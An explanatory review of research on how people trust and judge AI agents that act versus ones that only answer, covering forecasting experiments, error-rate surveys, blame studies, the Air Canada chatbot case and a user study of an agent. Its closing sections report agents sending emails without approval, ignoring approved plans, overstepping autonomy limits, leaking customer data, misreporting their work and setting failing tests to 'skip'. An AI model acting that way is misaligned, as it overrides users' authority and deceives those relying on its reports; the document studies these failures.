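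People may also judge forecasts by more than their average error. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes later experiments by Dietvorst and Bharti on what they call diminishing sensitivity to error, meaning that the difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by two feels larger than the difference between being off by 10 and by 12. If one forecaster is always off by five and another is exactly right half the time and off by ten the other half, their average error is the same, but someone with diminishing sensitivity will prefer the second. Algorithms tend to resemble the first forecaster and people the second. In these experiments, participants became more likely to choose their own predictions as the task grew more uncertain, even though the algorithm always followed the best possible strategy.

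This is a preference for a chance at perfection rather than an expectation of it. It can't explain all of the 2015 results either, because participants in those studies thought the model was more likely than the human to produce a perfect forecast, even in the conditions where few of them chose the model.

A simpler explanation is that people expect humans to learn more than machines do. The 2015 participants rated human forecasters as better at learning from mistakes and at improving with practice. Someone who believes this will expect a machine to be more likely to repeat an error than a human. That is correct for a fixed statistical model. For an AI agent, it depends on whether the agent remembers corrections and how often the developer updates it, and most users would find it hard to know either.

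### Relying on machines before they err

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people gave advice more weight from the start when they thought it came from an algorithm, which is evidence against an aversion to algorithms as such. In the first experiment, 202 participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice and then gave a second estimate. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound below his actual weight. Some participants read that it came from an algorithm, and others that it was the average estimate of earlier participants.

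The measure was "weight on advice", the share of the distance to the advice that a person moves:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who ignores the advice scores 0%, and someone who adopts it completely scores 100%. Participants averaged 45% when they thought the advice came from an algorithm and 30% when they thought it came from people. A participant who first guessed 143 pounds would have moved to 152 in the first case and to 149 in the second.

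The same pattern appeared when participants forecast the rank of pop songs (37% against 21%) and guessed how attractive one stranger would find another (38% against 26%). Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers, many recruited through the mailing list of a society for the study of judgment, to predict the attraction result. On average, they predicted that people would give *less* weight to the algorithm.

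These results are compatible with algorithm aversion because nobody in Logg and colleagues' experiments saw the algorithm make a mistake. One experiment reused the airline task from the 2015 studies without any feedback. Participants chose whose estimate would determine their bonus, and 88% chose the algorithm over another participant, while 66% chose it over themselves. The gap suggests that some apparent aversion to algorithms is really overconfidence. Logg and colleagues also gave forecasting questions to 70 US national security professionals, who heavily discounted advice from any source and were less accurate than lay participants who had received algorithmic advice.

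*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, combined 442 results from 163 studies of whether people prefer AI or humans, with 82,078 participants in total. It sorted the results by whether people saw AI as more capable than humans in the situation and whether the decision seemed to call for personal treatment. People preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations when it seemed more capable and personal treatment seemed unnecessary. They preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations in all other situations.

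MIT Sloan's examples of the first kind include predicting a product's sales and estimating the period of a painting. It is nearly a truism that people prefer AI where it seems more capable. The role of personal treatment is more informative, and it bears on OpenClaw's two jobs. Finding a tuition deadline requires little knowledge of the student as an individual, but writing to her professor requires a lot. She might therefore resist the agent's help with emails even if it only drafted them.

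There is good evidence that people become less willing to rely on an algorithm after seeing it err, which sometimes leaves them worse off. Evidence that the *same* error reduces trust in a machine more than in a person is weaker. Part of the difference comes from higher starting expectations and part from people's preference for their own judgment, and Rieger and colleagues found no difference in forgiveness when they showed comparable errors by an AI and by humans. The experiments also mostly concern forecasts and numerical estimates. People might react differently to a language model that fluently explains a wrong answer than to a formula that outputs a wrong number.

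### Acceptable error rates

People can demand more accuracy from machines than from other people even before they see an error. An easy but crude way to test this is to ask them how many errors they would accept from each.

*Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) was prompted by an AI error at a Copenhagen hospital. The radiology department had introduced an AI tool that diagnosed osteoarthritis from knee X-rays, and it misclassified its first patient. The team was surprised at how sceptical this made them, and asked colleagues at a morning conference how often human readers, and then an AI, may make mistakes on such images. The 44 staff members in the analysis accepted an average error rate of 11.3% from humans and 6.8% from AI.

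In earlier research, the human error rate on this kind of scoring was 10–14%, and the tool's was 13%. The error rate the staff would accept from colleagues was close to the actual human rate, but the rate they would accept from AI was about half that of the tool they had just installed.

Lenskjold and colleagues polled one department informally by phone and asked everyone about humans first, which encourages people to compare AI with humans. They also excluded, as an outlier, one person who would have accepted 30% errors from humans and 80% from AI. Including that person shrinks the gap from 4.5 percentage points to about 3.3.

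The German survey by Rebitschek and colleagues was far larger and assigned people at random. After answering questions about credit scoring, half the respondents judged computer programs and half judged human experts on three further tasks: picking suitable job applicants, predicting whether offenders would commit another crime, and judging whether insured people live healthily. For each task, they imagined 100 people and said how many mistakes they expected and the most they would accept.

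Respondents accepted about 5–7 algorithmic errors in 100, although they expected 20 to 30. Most wanted far fewer errors than either algorithms or human experts can achieve, and the number they accepted did not differ consistently between the two. They were somewhat stricter with algorithms in judgments about job applicants. People over 29 accepted one or two more errors per 100 from experts, while younger people accepted about four more from algorithms. Any double standard in these data is small and depends on the respondent's age and the task.

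Such answers don't show what people would do in practice. Respondents could demand an error rate of 5% without having to give up speed or money, or choose a worse human instead. An error rate that looks low can also mean that most of a system's flags are wrong. About 21 in 1,000 German consumers default within a year. On average, respondents would have let a credit-scoring system miss one of those 21 and wrongly flag 58 of the 979 reliable payers. That is a false alarm rate of only 6%, but the system would flag 78 people and be wrong about three-quarters of them. Probably few respondents would have accepted the result in that form.

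Forcing people to make trade-offs seems to weaken the double standard. In *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions being made by artificial intelligence*, patients with an eye disease ranked ways of making treatment decisions that varied in the error rate, in whether a human or an AI decided, and in whether anyone checked the decision. The error rate and the presence of a check mattered much more to patients than whether the decision-maker was human or AI, and they hardly minded whether a human or an AI did the checking. Some patients wrote that AI should not be used at all, but the rankings as a whole did not reflect that view.

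*A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence* (Scheetz, Rothschild and colleagues, 2021) collected replies from 632 eye specialists, radiologists, radiation oncologists and dermatologists in Australia and New Zealand. For disease screening, 64.1% thought an AI would have to outperform the average specialist. Response rates were only 5% to 20%, so the sample may lean towards people with strong views. This standard also needn't reflect a harsher view of machine errors. Replacing a working arrangement takes effort and carries risks, so a tool that is no more accurate than the people already doing the job needs some other advantage, such as lower cost or greater speed, to justify the change.

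Interviews give a better idea of people's reasons. In *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, women in Sweden were much more willing to accept a missed cancer from a radiologist than from an AI. Many said that people naturally make mistakes, but healthcare technology should work. They also asked why anyone would introduce an AI that made mistakes. Two worried that a faulty AI would make the same mistake systematically, whereas a radiologist might miss a few cancers in a day.

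This last reason justifies some extra strictness. Suppose 100 radiologists and one AI system each miss 5% of cancers. The expected number of missed cancers is the same, but the radiologists probably make different mistakes, so a second radiologist has a fair chance of catching what the first one missed. If every hospital uses the same AI, a second reading by that AI will usually repeat the mistake, and a bad update could harm patients everywhere at once. The same reasoning applies to an agent that thousands of people use. But it supports limits on correlated failures specifically, since a lower average error rate wouldn't remove that danger.

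People set the strictest standards for self-driving cars. *Derivation of harmonised high-level safety requirements for self-driving cars using railway experience* cites a survey whose respondents wanted driverless cars to be four to five times safer than cars with human drivers, which would mean at most 20 to 25 deaths over a distance in which human drivers caused 100. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) traced such demands partly to algorithm aversion and partly to drivers' belief that they are better than average. Someone who thinks she drives much more safely than other people would see a car that matches the average driver as a step down, so she would hold it to the standard she thinks she already meets.

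People often say they would tolerate fewer errors from machines than from humans, most clearly in medicine and driving. But the one large randomised comparison found no consistent difference. Patients who had to weigh accuracy against other factors cared mainly about accuracy.

### Blame

Blame is about what has already happened, so a person can blame an agent for a mistake without expecting another one, or blame herself for trusting it and never use it again. Most research on how people divide blame between humans and machines concerns car crashes, where a human and a machine often share control.

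Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, presented cases in which a car with a primary and a secondary driver hits and kills a pedestrian. Either driver could be a human or a machine. If only one driver made an error, people blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. If a human and a machine shared control and both made errors, people blamed the machine less.

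Awad and colleagues worry that this will lead the public to under-react to faulty AI in cars. If juries settle who pays for crashes, and jurors put most of the blame on the human, manufacturers will have less incentive to fix their systems. They suggest federal safety laws may be needed instead.

In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants mainly blamed the driver for a crash even when he had become less able to avoid it, for instance because his mind had wandered. They recognised that he was less aware and less able to step in, but still assigned responsibility the same way. The same study cites evidence that people shift responsibility to the vehicle or its manufacturer when the car has no steering wheel, pedals or other means of taking over.

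Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, compared how much people blamed automated vehicles and human drivers, instead of asking them to divide blame between the two. People took the difficulty of the situation into account for both, but blamed the automated vehicle more regardless of difficulty.

These findings are compatible because whether people blame a machine more than a person depends on who else could have prevented the harm. When a machine replaces a human driver, people blame it more than they would blame the human. But if a human is also present and could have intervened, that person takes much of the blame.

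A user whose agent asks for approval is in much the same position as the driver with a hand near the wheel. If the student clicks "approve" on an email with the wrong date, the professor may well blame her for it, even if she had approved twenty harmless steps in the previous ten minutes. This extrapolates from studies of fatal crashes to a mistake in an email. Participants in those studies were neither the driver nor the victim, so the comparison concerns how an onlooker would judge the student. She could judge the agent more harshly than an onlooker would.

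### Which studies concern actions

The studies differ in what the machine did and in whether anyone could reject its output before it took effect:

| Study | What it measured | What the machine did | Advice or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues | Reliance and confidence after errors | Made forecasts that determined a bonus | In between |
| Logg and colleagues, photograph, songs and attraction | Reliance before any error | Suggested a number that people could ignore | Advice |
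| Rebitschek and colleagues | Acceptable error rate | Assessed people for lenders, courts, employers and insurers | Mostly advice |
| Lenskjold and colleagues | Acceptable error rate | Diagnosed X-rays and sorted patients, with human review later | In between |
| Awad and colleagues | Blame | Drove, sharing control with a second driver | Action |
| Franklin and colleagues | Blame | Drove | Action |

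The most famous of these experiments, the 2015 studies, are unusual because participants decided whether to delegate on the basis of errors that had done no harm. The forecasts they watched first affected nothing, but those who then handed over the next forecasts could not reject a bad one before it cost them money. A user who tries an agent on drafts before letting it send anything makes a similar choice.

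Evidence about loss of confidence therefore comes mainly from forecasts and advice, while evidence about blame comes from machines that act. These studies cannot show whether people judge a machine's actions more harshly than its answers, because the task, the stakes and the question all differed as well. The clinicians' survey comes closest to a controlled comparison, since the same specialists set standards for two uses of AI. When AI supported a specialist's diagnosis, 80.1% wanted it to outperform the average specialist, compared with 64.1% when it screened for disease. If people were strictest where a human is least involved, one would expect the opposite. But a specialist gains little from an adviser who is no better than she is, while an average screening tool could still reach patients whom no specialist would otherwise see.

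## Why a wrong action is judged differently from a wrong answer

There is a reasonable case for accepting fewer errors from an AI agent that acts than from one that only answers. Whether people do accept fewer is a separate matter, and the evidence on it is thin. The case for a stricter standard goes like this:

1. A user can check an answer before it has any effect. Once an agent has acted, it is too late to check first.
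2. Some actions can't be undone.
3. Other people may see an action, and they will usually take it as the user's own doing.
4. An agent that acts may do something the user never authorised.
5. Therefore, the user should tolerate a lower rate of errors in actions than in answers.

The harm an error does depends partly on whether someone checks the work, whether the error can be undone, and whether anyone sees it. Authorisation is a separate issue, because an agent can do the work correctly and still exceed its authority.

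### How many wrong answers get through

Some numbers make the point about checking easier to assess. Let e be the agent's error rate, c the share of wrong answers that the user catches before acting on them, and u the share of the harm from a wrong action that she can undo afterwards. If h is the harm done by an error that nobody catches or undoes, then on average

harm per answer = e × (1 − c) × h

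harm per action = e × (1 − u) × h

Say OpenClaw gets 5% of dates wrong. The student catches 60% of the wrong dates when she reads them in an answer, but can't undo anything once an email has gone. Out of 100 answers, five are wrong, she catches three, and two do harm. Out of 100 emails, all five wrong ones do harm. For its emails to be as safe as its answers, the agent would need an error rate of 2%. (This leaves out the time she spends checking, which may be the reason she wanted an agent in the first place.)

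The gap between a wrong answer and a wrong action disappears if the user never checks the answer, and people often check badly. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) summarises two experiments in which participants supervised a simulated life-support system. An automated aid diagnosed faults, and participants could look up the readings to verify each diagnosis. When the aid got a diagnosis wrong, 21% of participants followed it in one experiment and 75% in the other. Most of those who followed it had not checked properly. Only a minority of the participants who had looked at all the relevant readings made the mistake.

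In the formula, 1 − c was therefore 0.21 in the experiment where people checked the diagnoses better and 0.75 in the other. If a 10% error rate is acceptable for an aid whose diagnoses a person can reject, we can work out what error rate would do the same harm in an aid that acts irreversibly on its own diagnoses. That rate is about 2% if people check the first aid as well as they did in the better experiment, and 7.5% if they check it as badly as in the worse one. A stricter standard for the aid that acts is justified in both cases, but it should be much stricter when people are good at checking.

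Trained professionals also follow wrong answers that they could have checked and rejected. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which a cockpit message falsely told pilots that an engine was on fire and left the response to them. The pilots had been reminded that five other indicators of fire were available, but nearly all of them shut down the engine anyway. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

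Poor checking can also make people look more tolerant of wrong answers than they are. Suppose OpenClaw gets 10 of 100 answers and 10 of 100 emails wrong. The recipients write back about every wrong email, but the student discovers only half of the wrong answers. As far as she knows, the agent gets 5% of answers and 10% of emails wrong. She will trust it less with emails even if she reacts the same way to every error she knows about. A comparison of trust in everyday use would therefore have to count both the errors the agent made and the errors people noticed.

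### Irreversible and public errors

Irreversibility doesn't separate actions from answers very well. Some actions can't be undone, but many are easy to reverse. If OpenClaw moves a file to the wrong folder, the student can move it back. Advice can also lead to irreversible harm, as when a patient takes a dangerous dose because a chatbot gave the wrong figure.

When an action is reversible, the formula can even allow more wrong actions than wrong answers. If the student can undo 90% of the harm from a misfiled document but catches only 25% of wrong answers, a wrong answer does 0.75h of harm on average and a wrong filing does 0.1h. She could then tolerate seven and a half times as many filing errors as wrong answers of the same seriousness. Strictness is warranted when an irreversible step is taken without review, and an agent's action is only the most direct way for that to happen.

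The point about other people seeing the mistake has a similar weakness. A student who copies a wrong date from the agent's answer into her own email will look just as careless to the professor as one whose agent sent the email. It can also help that someone else sees the mistake, because the professor may notice the wrong date and reply. Nobody else reads the agent's private answer about the tuition deadline, so that mistake may go unnoticed until the student is charged a late fee.

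But these objections don't remove one difference. If the agent sends the email, the professor reads words that appear to come from the student but that the student has never seen. The student has to answer for a tone, a promise or a question she didn't choose. She would also have had to answer for a date she had copied, but she would at least have known she was sending it.

### Acting without permission

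The simplest reply to the point about authorisation is that the user asked for the job to be done. People delegate to avoid approving every step, and an agent that keeps stopping to ask gives them little of what they wanted. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) counts it as a failure when an agent holds back after the user has clearly told it to go ahead, as well as when it goes too far.

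The paper describes a test of agents that run errands such as booking tables, paying deposits and calling pharmacies. Some runs contain a trap, where acting without asking risks violating the user's trust. Each trap has a matched control in which acting is right, so an agent can't score well by refusing everything. Fo, the researchers' own agent, completed 71% of the errands and kept the user's trust on 94% of the trap runs. The underlying models without Fo's additions completed 50–64% and kept trust on 59–75%. These scores measure behavior in a test and don't establish how real users would have felt about it, but they do suggest that an agent can improve at respecting limits without completing fewer errands.

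There are two separate reasons to judge an agent's actions more strictly than its answers. The first is expected harm, and its strength varies from task to task. The second is permission, which applies even to an agent that never makes a mistake. If the student wanted to read an email before it went out and the agent sent it without showing her, she has a complaint about the agent's integrity whether it gets 5% of its dates wrong or none of them.

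### The Air Canada chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims case before the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, tests the distinction between answers and actions. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and later one back, then applied for the reduced rate. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel.

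By the definition used so far, this was an answer error. The chatbot changed nothing itself, and Moffatt read its reply before deciding to buy. The reply linked to a page that gave the correct rule, but according to the law firm Lerners, Moffatt didn't open it.

Air Canada argued along these lines, pointing out that the correct information was elsewhere on its site. The tribunal rejected the argument, finding that the airline had not explained why its bereavement travel page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. It also rejected the suggestion that the airline was not liable for what the chatbot told people, because the chatbot was part of the website and Air Canada was responsible for everything on it.

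The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and did not enforce the chatbot's answer as a contract. It found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care that its statements were accurate, that Moffatt had reasonably relied on them, and that Moffatt had lost money as a result. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, based on the difference between what Moffatt had paid and the bereavement fares. With interest and fees, Air Canada owed C$812.02.

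So a chance to check does not necessarily excuse whoever supplied a wrong answer, which counts against any simple rule that answers are forgivable and actions are not. The chatbot's reply was an answer to Moffatt, but it was much more like an action for Air Canada, which had put the chatbot to work making statements in the airline's name. No employee reviewed the reply before it reached Moffatt, and the company discovered the consequence only when he asked for money back.

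The same is true of OpenClaw's email. To the professor, the wrong date is information he could check against his own calendar, but to the student it is something her agent has already done. Whether an error counts as an answer error or an action error therefore depends on whose judgment it had to pass through, and any message an agent sends to a third party can be both. Commentary on the case also mixes the two. Business Law Today describes it as a reminder that companies remain liable for the "actions" of their AI tools, although this tool only gave advice.

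The ruling itself is a small example of how easily a wrong answer goes unnoticed. The two tickets cost $794.98 and $845.38, which adds up to $1,640.36, but the tribunal gave the total as $1,630.36. It also gave the cost of one bereavement fare as $10 more than its own figures add up to. The two errors made the damages $20 too low, which a reader would have no reason to suspect without redoing the sums.

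*Moffatt v. Air Canada* carries limited weight as law. Business Law Today notes that it is not a court decision. Barry Sookman, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot* (2024), calls it an incremental development, since earlier law had focused on liability for tools that people had programmed in advance. Air Canada also defended itself poorly, relying on the terms of its tariff without providing a copy. The case was about who pays for an error, not whether customers would use the chatbot again.

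### From information to recommendation to action

Long before AI agents existed, researchers began comparing aids that reached different points in the four stages of automation. In 1990, Crocoll and Coury compared aids that reported the status of a situation with aids that recommended what to do. Sarter and Schroeder later made the same comparison with pilots in simulated flights, and Manzey and colleagues describe the findings.

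The pilots had to deal with ice on the wings or the tailplane, and each required a different response. One display showed only where the ice was, while another also recommended what to do. Both helped considerably when they were accurate. When they were inaccurate, pilots did worse than those with no aid, and the loss was greater with the display that made recommendations. Pilots followed its wrong recommendations even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted them.

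In 2007, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman found that every aid they tested for command-and-control decisions improved performance when its advice was accurate and reduced accuracy when its advice was wrong. The reduction was largest when the aid named a single best decision.

None of these aids took any action, and a recommendation is still an answer, so the experiments compared less directive answers with more directive ones. The results give a reason to worry about systems that act, since people seem to think less for themselves as the machine takes over more of the decision. But the experiments can't establish what happens when the machine also carries out the decision.

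In their first experiment, Manzey and colleagues had 56 engineering students work with the same kind of life-support simulation. One group's aid only diagnosed each fault. A second group's aid also listed suitable actions, which the participants had to carry out themselves. A third group's aid carried out the whole repair once the participant had confirmed the diagnosis and the plan. A control group worked without an aid.

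The aids improved performance and reduced workload, and the size of the benefit depended on how much the aid did. When the aid stopped working, participants who had used the most automated version had trouble going back to manual control. Participants tended to check too little and follow wrong diagnoses whichever aid they had. Even the most automated aid needed the participant's approval before making a repair, but this apparently did not make people careful enough to avoid the problem.

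An earlier experiment by Lorenz and colleagues removed that requirement. One aid gave a diagnosis and recommended actions, while the other also carried out the actions unless the participant vetoed them. People whose aid would act on its own spent more time cross-checking its diagnoses and coped better when it failed completely. This is the closest these older studies come to showing that people are warier of a machine that acts. However, the veto had a fixed time limit, so the groups worked under different time pressure. Manzey and colleagues also mention strong practice effects and conclude that the results are hard to interpret.

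*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compares partial and full automation in a weapons task. Under partial automation, the computer located and identified the target, and the pilot decided whether to fire. Under full automation, the pilot gave up that decision too. Pilots responded faster to a monitoring task under partial automation. Citing measured performance rather than pilots' preferences, the paper recommends leaving the final decision to fire with the pilot.

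In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues did a meta-analysis of 18 experiments on how more automation affects performance. They used a rank correlation, which runs from −1 (more automation always goes with worse results) to 1 (more automation always goes with better results). The correlation was 0.51 while the automation worked and −0.34 when it broke down and people had to take over.

Onnasch and colleagues then looked at six experiments in which automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. For these, the correlation after a breakdown was −0.90, which suggests that people are much less able to step in once a machine has taken over the choice. That figure calls for caution because only two of the six experiments measured what happened after a breakdown, and both came from the same group in Berlin. Onnasch and colleagues also had to use ranks based on whether each difference was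 statistically significant, because few of the original papers reported effect sizes.

Jamieson and Skraaning question more broadly whether such experiments can predict performance in any reasonably complex system, because they think the behaviour of complex systems is emergent and essentially unpredictable. An agent with access to someone's files, browser and email is probably more like those systems than like an aid for identifying nine possible faults in a space capsule.

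All of this research mainly measures performance. A participant who performs badly after the aid fails may have trusted it completely until then, and may still trust it afterwards. The experiments support the case for a stricter standard, because an error is more dangerous when the person who might correct it has stopped following the task. However, they don't directly measure how many errors people will accept.

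### Twenty students and one email

Pochampally and colleagues at Virginia Tech measured trust in an agent that both gave advice and took actions. None of their 20 participants had used OpenClaw, though all had used ChatGPT. Each spent about 45 minutes in the study and completed five tasks in the same order, using invented documents and a test email account.

After each task, participants gave seven ratings from 1 to 5. These included how successful the agent had been, how much they trusted it, and how much they wanted it to ask before acting. The averages for those three measures were:

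| Task | Success | Trust | Wish for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the tuition deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send the email | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend an internship | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check the final assignment | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Trust in the agent was 0.85 points lower for the email than for the internship recommendation, and the wish for approval was more than two points higher. After correction for multiple comparisons, trust was significantly lower for the email than for the deadline, the recommendation and the assignment check. The wish for approval was significantly higher for the email than for every other task.

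Other ratings differed much less between tasks. There was no significant difference in how much supervision participants thought the agent required, how well they had understood what it would do, or how much they wanted to check the result by hand. They wanted to be asked before the email went out, which is different from wanting to do more checking in general.

Trust returned to 3.95 on the next task, the recommendation. If the unreviewed email had damaged participants' trust in OpenClaw as a whole, the recommendation's rating should have fallen too. Biswas and colleagues found that beliefs about an AI's accuracy partly carry over between tasks, but here most of the drop was limited to the email. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people may carry over a general view of an agent's competence but decide separately, for each type of task, how much freedom to give it.

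Trust may have been lower for the email simply because OpenClaw did that task worse. Participants rated it the least successful of the five tasks by more than half a point. The other averages count somewhat against this explanation, because the schedule was rated half a point less successful than the assignment check, yet trust was about the same for both. But four averages can't settle the question. The published averages don't show how much trust fell among participants who gave the email a 4 or 5 for success, which would help test this explanation.

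Some of the gap between the ratings for approval, 4.65 and 2.50, may exist because only the email task ended with a step to approve. A person can want an agent to ask before sending an email, but it is less clear what she would want it to ask before recommending an internship, since she is free to ignore the recommendation.

Pochampally and colleagues rely most on a comparison with the assignment check, the task with the highest stakes. A student who submits the wrong file could lose marks, but trust in that task was fairly high and the wish for approval was the lowest of any task. They conclude that high stakes alone don't make people withdraw trust, and that a combination of irreversibility and visibility to others probably does.

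The first half of this conclusion is well supported for advice, because OpenClaw only identified the right file and left the submission to the student. No high-stakes task had the agent act, so the evidence can't establish that stakes don't matter for actions. The part about irreversibility has even weaker support. Pochampally and colleagues' table classes the assignment check as irreversible, but the irreversible step is submitting the assignment, which the agent didn't do. The ratings fit a simpler explanation, that people want to be asked when the agent itself takes the final step.

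Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that the email and the assignment check differed in whether anyone else would see the result, whether it could be undone, what kind of action was involved and what the social consequences might be. The fixed task order may also have had an effect, because the email was the first task in which OpenClaw contacted anyone. All the participants were computer science students at one university, and they used a version of one agent that sends emails without showing them to the user first.

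More importantly, the experimenters planned no errors, so they did not compare wrong actions with wrong answers. They did not, for example, make OpenClaw give a wrong deadline to some students and send a wrong date to others. The study therefore shows something about how people react to being bypassed, but very little about how they tolerate errors. Pochampally and colleagues write that users would often accept imperfect output but not unauthorised action, and the second claim is better supported than the first.

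### Delegation regret and automation surprise

Participants also wrote down the most confusing or risky part of each task. For the email task, all 20 mentioned that OpenClaw had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. Yet most thought the email was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for cases like this, where the user regrets that the agent acted without asking, even though it did the work well.

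The unanimity is a little less striking because participants were asked to name a risk. Even someone who was content with the email had to write something, and sending without a preview was the obvious answer. Nobody was asked directly whether they regretted delegating the task. But the ratings support the same conclusion, as do answers from the end of the session, when one participant wrote that it was "scary to see it send out emails on my behalf".

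Delegation regret resembles automation surprise, a problem that Sarter and Woods documented in aviation. Cockpit automation sometimes did something correct that the crew had not expected, which left them confused about what it was doing or why. In both cases, the person can be unhappy even when the automation worked properly.

Surprise and delegation regret have different remedies. A pilot who is surprised by a change of altitude needs to understand the system better, and a display that announced and explained the change in advance would have prevented the surprise. A student with delegation regret may have understood what the agent was going to do. Telling her "I am now sending the email" would not help unless she had time to read it and could say no.

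The participant who told OpenClaw to send the email but still expected a review was probably not surprised when it was sent. They explained that a person might want to add or leave out some context. They wanted the final say over the email, and a more accurate agent would not give them that.

The schedule task looks more like automation surprise, although Pochampally and colleagues count it as delegation regret too. The extra file surprised eight of the 20 participants, and one complained that the agent hadn't mentioned it. A line in the reply saying where the file was would probably have resolved that complaint, but it wouldn't have helped the people who wanted to see the email first.

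A plain error is a third kind of problem. If OpenClaw sends a wrong date, the user is unhappy with the work, and better work would fix that. The three problems can occur together. An agent might send an email that the student didn't expect, hadn't approved and wouldn't have written, and she may not be able to say which bothers her most.

| Problem | What the user objects to | What would have prevented it |
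|---|---|---|
| Error | The work was wrong | More accurate work |
| Automation surprise | The action was unexpected or hard to understand | Clear notice and explanation |
| Delegation regret | The agent did not ask first | A chance to review and refuse |

Delegation regret did not make participants reject agents. At the end of the session, 18 of the 20 rated OpenClaw riskier than an ordinary chatbot, but 14 rated it more capable and none ruled out using it. Nine would limit it to low-risk personal tasks, and seven would use it for many everyday tasks. Fifteen chose a better preview before the agent acts, making it the most requested improvement.

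The participants may have had this preference before the study. Pochampally and colleagues chose the 20 from a group of 64 students they had surveyed. Only 6% of the 64 preferred to delegate fully to automated systems, while 42% were comfortable sharing control and 33% wanted mostly manual control. An agent that acts without asking may therefore go against what many people wanted before they started using it. It is unknown whether this preference fades as people get used to the agent, since each participant spent less than an hour with it.

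### Separating the error from the action

An experiment that directly compared wrong actions with wrong answers would have to keep the error the same. Comparing a bad draft with a bad email that the agent has sent would not be enough, because some people would catch the mistake in the draft. The draft would then do less harm, and that alone might explain any difference in trust.

One solution is to use a mistake that the user can't spot at the time. Imagine that OpenClaw writes the professor an email about a meeting and names the wrong room, and only the professor knows the right one. For half the participants, chosen at random, the agent sends the email itself. The others receive the same text as a draft and send it themselves. Everyone then gets the same reply from the professor pointing out the mistake, so the groups differ only in who sent the email.

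If trust falls further when the agent sends the email, people judge the action more harshly, but not necessarily because of the mistake. Sending without asking could lower trust even if the room were right, as the Virginia Tech study suggests. The experiment would therefore also need two groups whose email contains no mistake, one where the agent sends it without asking and one where it only drafts it. The loss of trust in the agent that sent the correct email would measure delegation regret. To measure how much less people tolerate errors in actions, the experiment would compare how much the wrong room lowers trust when the agent sends the email with how much it lowers trust when the agent only drafts it.

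## Which agent failures make people stop delegating

None of the 20 Virginia Tech students ruled out using OpenClaw again after it sent an email without asking, but the session was short and the documents were invented, so they had little to lose. People who give agents real work every day have had far more chances to see one fail badly and stop using it.

Mittal and colleagues collected kinds of agent failure from Reddit posts, then asked 73 experienced users how serious each kind was and whether they would delegate similar tasks afterwards.

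### From 163,487 posts to 23 kinds of failure

Mittal and colleagues define an agentic delegation failure as a case where an agent acting for a user departs from how the user expects it to carry out the task. The definition covers an agent that deletes a file while fixing a bug, but not one that isn't good enough to fix the bug. The student's unreviewed email would count as a failure even if the professor liked it.

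The posts date from January 2025 to June 2026 and come from eight Reddit communities about coding tools, AI agents and language models. In each community, one researcher read posts until finding 15 that described a failure. The team drew up 17 categories from these 120 posts. They then had the language model GPT-5.1 search larger and larger samples for failures that the list didn't cover. A researcher checked its suggestions, and the team stopped when a round produced nothing new. The search added six categories, and the team sorted all 23 into seven groups.

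Finally, GPT-5.1 classified the whole collection. It found failures in 4,367 posts, or 2.7% of the total, and 6,623 separate instances within them.

| Group | Share of instances | One user's account | Mainly a failure of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termination and resource failure | 29.0% | The agent got stuck in a loop, apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times | Ability |
| Adherence failure | 26.8% | The user approved a plan and the agent did something else | Authorisation |
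| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | The agent reported updating 15 files but had left one unchanged | Honest reporting |
| Autonomy boundary failure | 15.7% | The user wanted only recommendations, but the agent started rewriting the content | Authorisation |
| Social norm violation | 6.8% | The agent gave wrong answers with complete confidence | Honest reporting |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | The agent gave out customers' names and reservation times | Authorisation |
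| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | Asked to make failing tests pass, the agent set them to "skip" | Honest reporting |

The last column is an addition to Mittal and colleagues' scheme that connects their groups to the grounds of trust. Honest reporting, like respect for authorisation, is a matter of integrity, but it has its own label because users often have little besides the agent's reports to judge by.

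Some groups fall under more than one heading. Adherence failures, for example, include both ignoring an instruction to ask before editing (authorisation) and drawing up a needlessly complicated plan (ability). If each of the 23 categories goes under one heading, about 41% of the instances concern authorisation, 33% ability and 26% honest reporting. These figures are rough, since moving one doubtful category, departures from an agreed plan, from authorisation to ability would change the first two to 30% and 44%. The definition also keeps the share for ability low because it excludes cases where the agent was merely not good enough.

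These shares don't measure how often agents fail. People post about failures that are unusual, damaging or funny, and one community, r/ClaudeAI, supplied 46% of the posts that described a failure. Checked against human annotators, the classifier was right about 95% of the failures it flagged but missed about a third of those the annotators found. Mittal and colleagues use the posts to identify kinds of failure, which is reasonable.

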